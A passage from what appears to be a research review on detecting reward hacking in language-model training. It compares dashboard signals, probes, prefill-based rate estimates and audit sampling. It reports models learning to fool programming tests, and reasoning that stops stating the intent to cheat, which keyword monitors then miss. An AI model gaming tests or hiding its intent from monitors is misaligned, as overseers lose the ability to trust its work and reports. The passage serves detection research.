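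These figures are mainly useful for predicting a breakdown in learning, when the reward eventually levels off or falls. Gaming can instead keep the reward rising. Verma's signs of gaming are a steady or rising reward, growing KL divergence, increasingly nonsensical answers and a falling score from an independent judge. The judge's score falls only after quality has started to decline, so it detects the decline rather than predicting it.

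Earlier cases show how the usual limits can fail. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell sharply while the logged KL divergence stayed far below Verma's limit. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the spread of rewards disappeared without any gaming. An alarm based on the spread would have correctly indicated that learning had stalled, but a developer could have mistaken it for a sign of gaming.

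Dashboard figures are still worth watching because they take almost no effort to track and don't require a list of exploits. But Verma does not report how often the same signs appear in healthy runs. The evidence for SimHack and the probe is stronger, but it covers a narrower task.

### Exploits that nobody has listed

SimHack needs a program that can recognise hacks in the reference runs, and it works only for problems from the same collection. Beigi and colleagues' probe uses examples of loopholes that they planted. Their detectors of internal activity still worked on types of exploit that were not used to build them, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5. This is some evidence that such methods can generalise, but the new exploits, like the ones used to build the detectors, were ways to fool a programming test.

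EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* also tries to find exploits while they are rare. The researchers started a model's reasoning with a few words from a related model that had learned to exploit tests, then let it continue. They corrected the resulting exploit rate for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. Early in training, their estimates of the exploit rate were up to 100,000 times too low, but the trend in the estimates perfectly separated six types of exploit that later became common from ten cases in which exploits did not.

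EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to tell two kinds of training apart. The training also used example solutions instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers think exploits that nobody is monitoring are a harder problem.

Their results also suggest that searching the reasoning for stated intentions would miss many early exploits. At one early stage, the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% of 192 exploits later on. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change in their model, whose reasoning treated known hacks as correct solutions in 82% of cases at step 40 and 14% at step 200.

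An unlisted exploit may have side effects that a developer can notice. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, nine other words the researchers were tracking changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, apparently because the model was writing different kinds of stories. Rewarding "copper", which fits such stories easily, had almost no side effects. The agent that Wang and colleagues tested could find unlisted habits in training logs, but only after the habits were established. Moya and colleagues proved that a checker's records alone are not enough to identify the errors it accepts.

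Regular audits can give early warning without a list of exploits, provided the auditor can recognise a bad answer. If 1% of passing answers are gamed, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one gamed answer. If the log-odds of gaming rise by 0.1 a step, the gamed share reaches 1% about 35 steps before it reaches 25%, which is nearly as much warning as Beigi and colleagues got from their probe. The warning would be half as long if the log-odds rose twice as fast.
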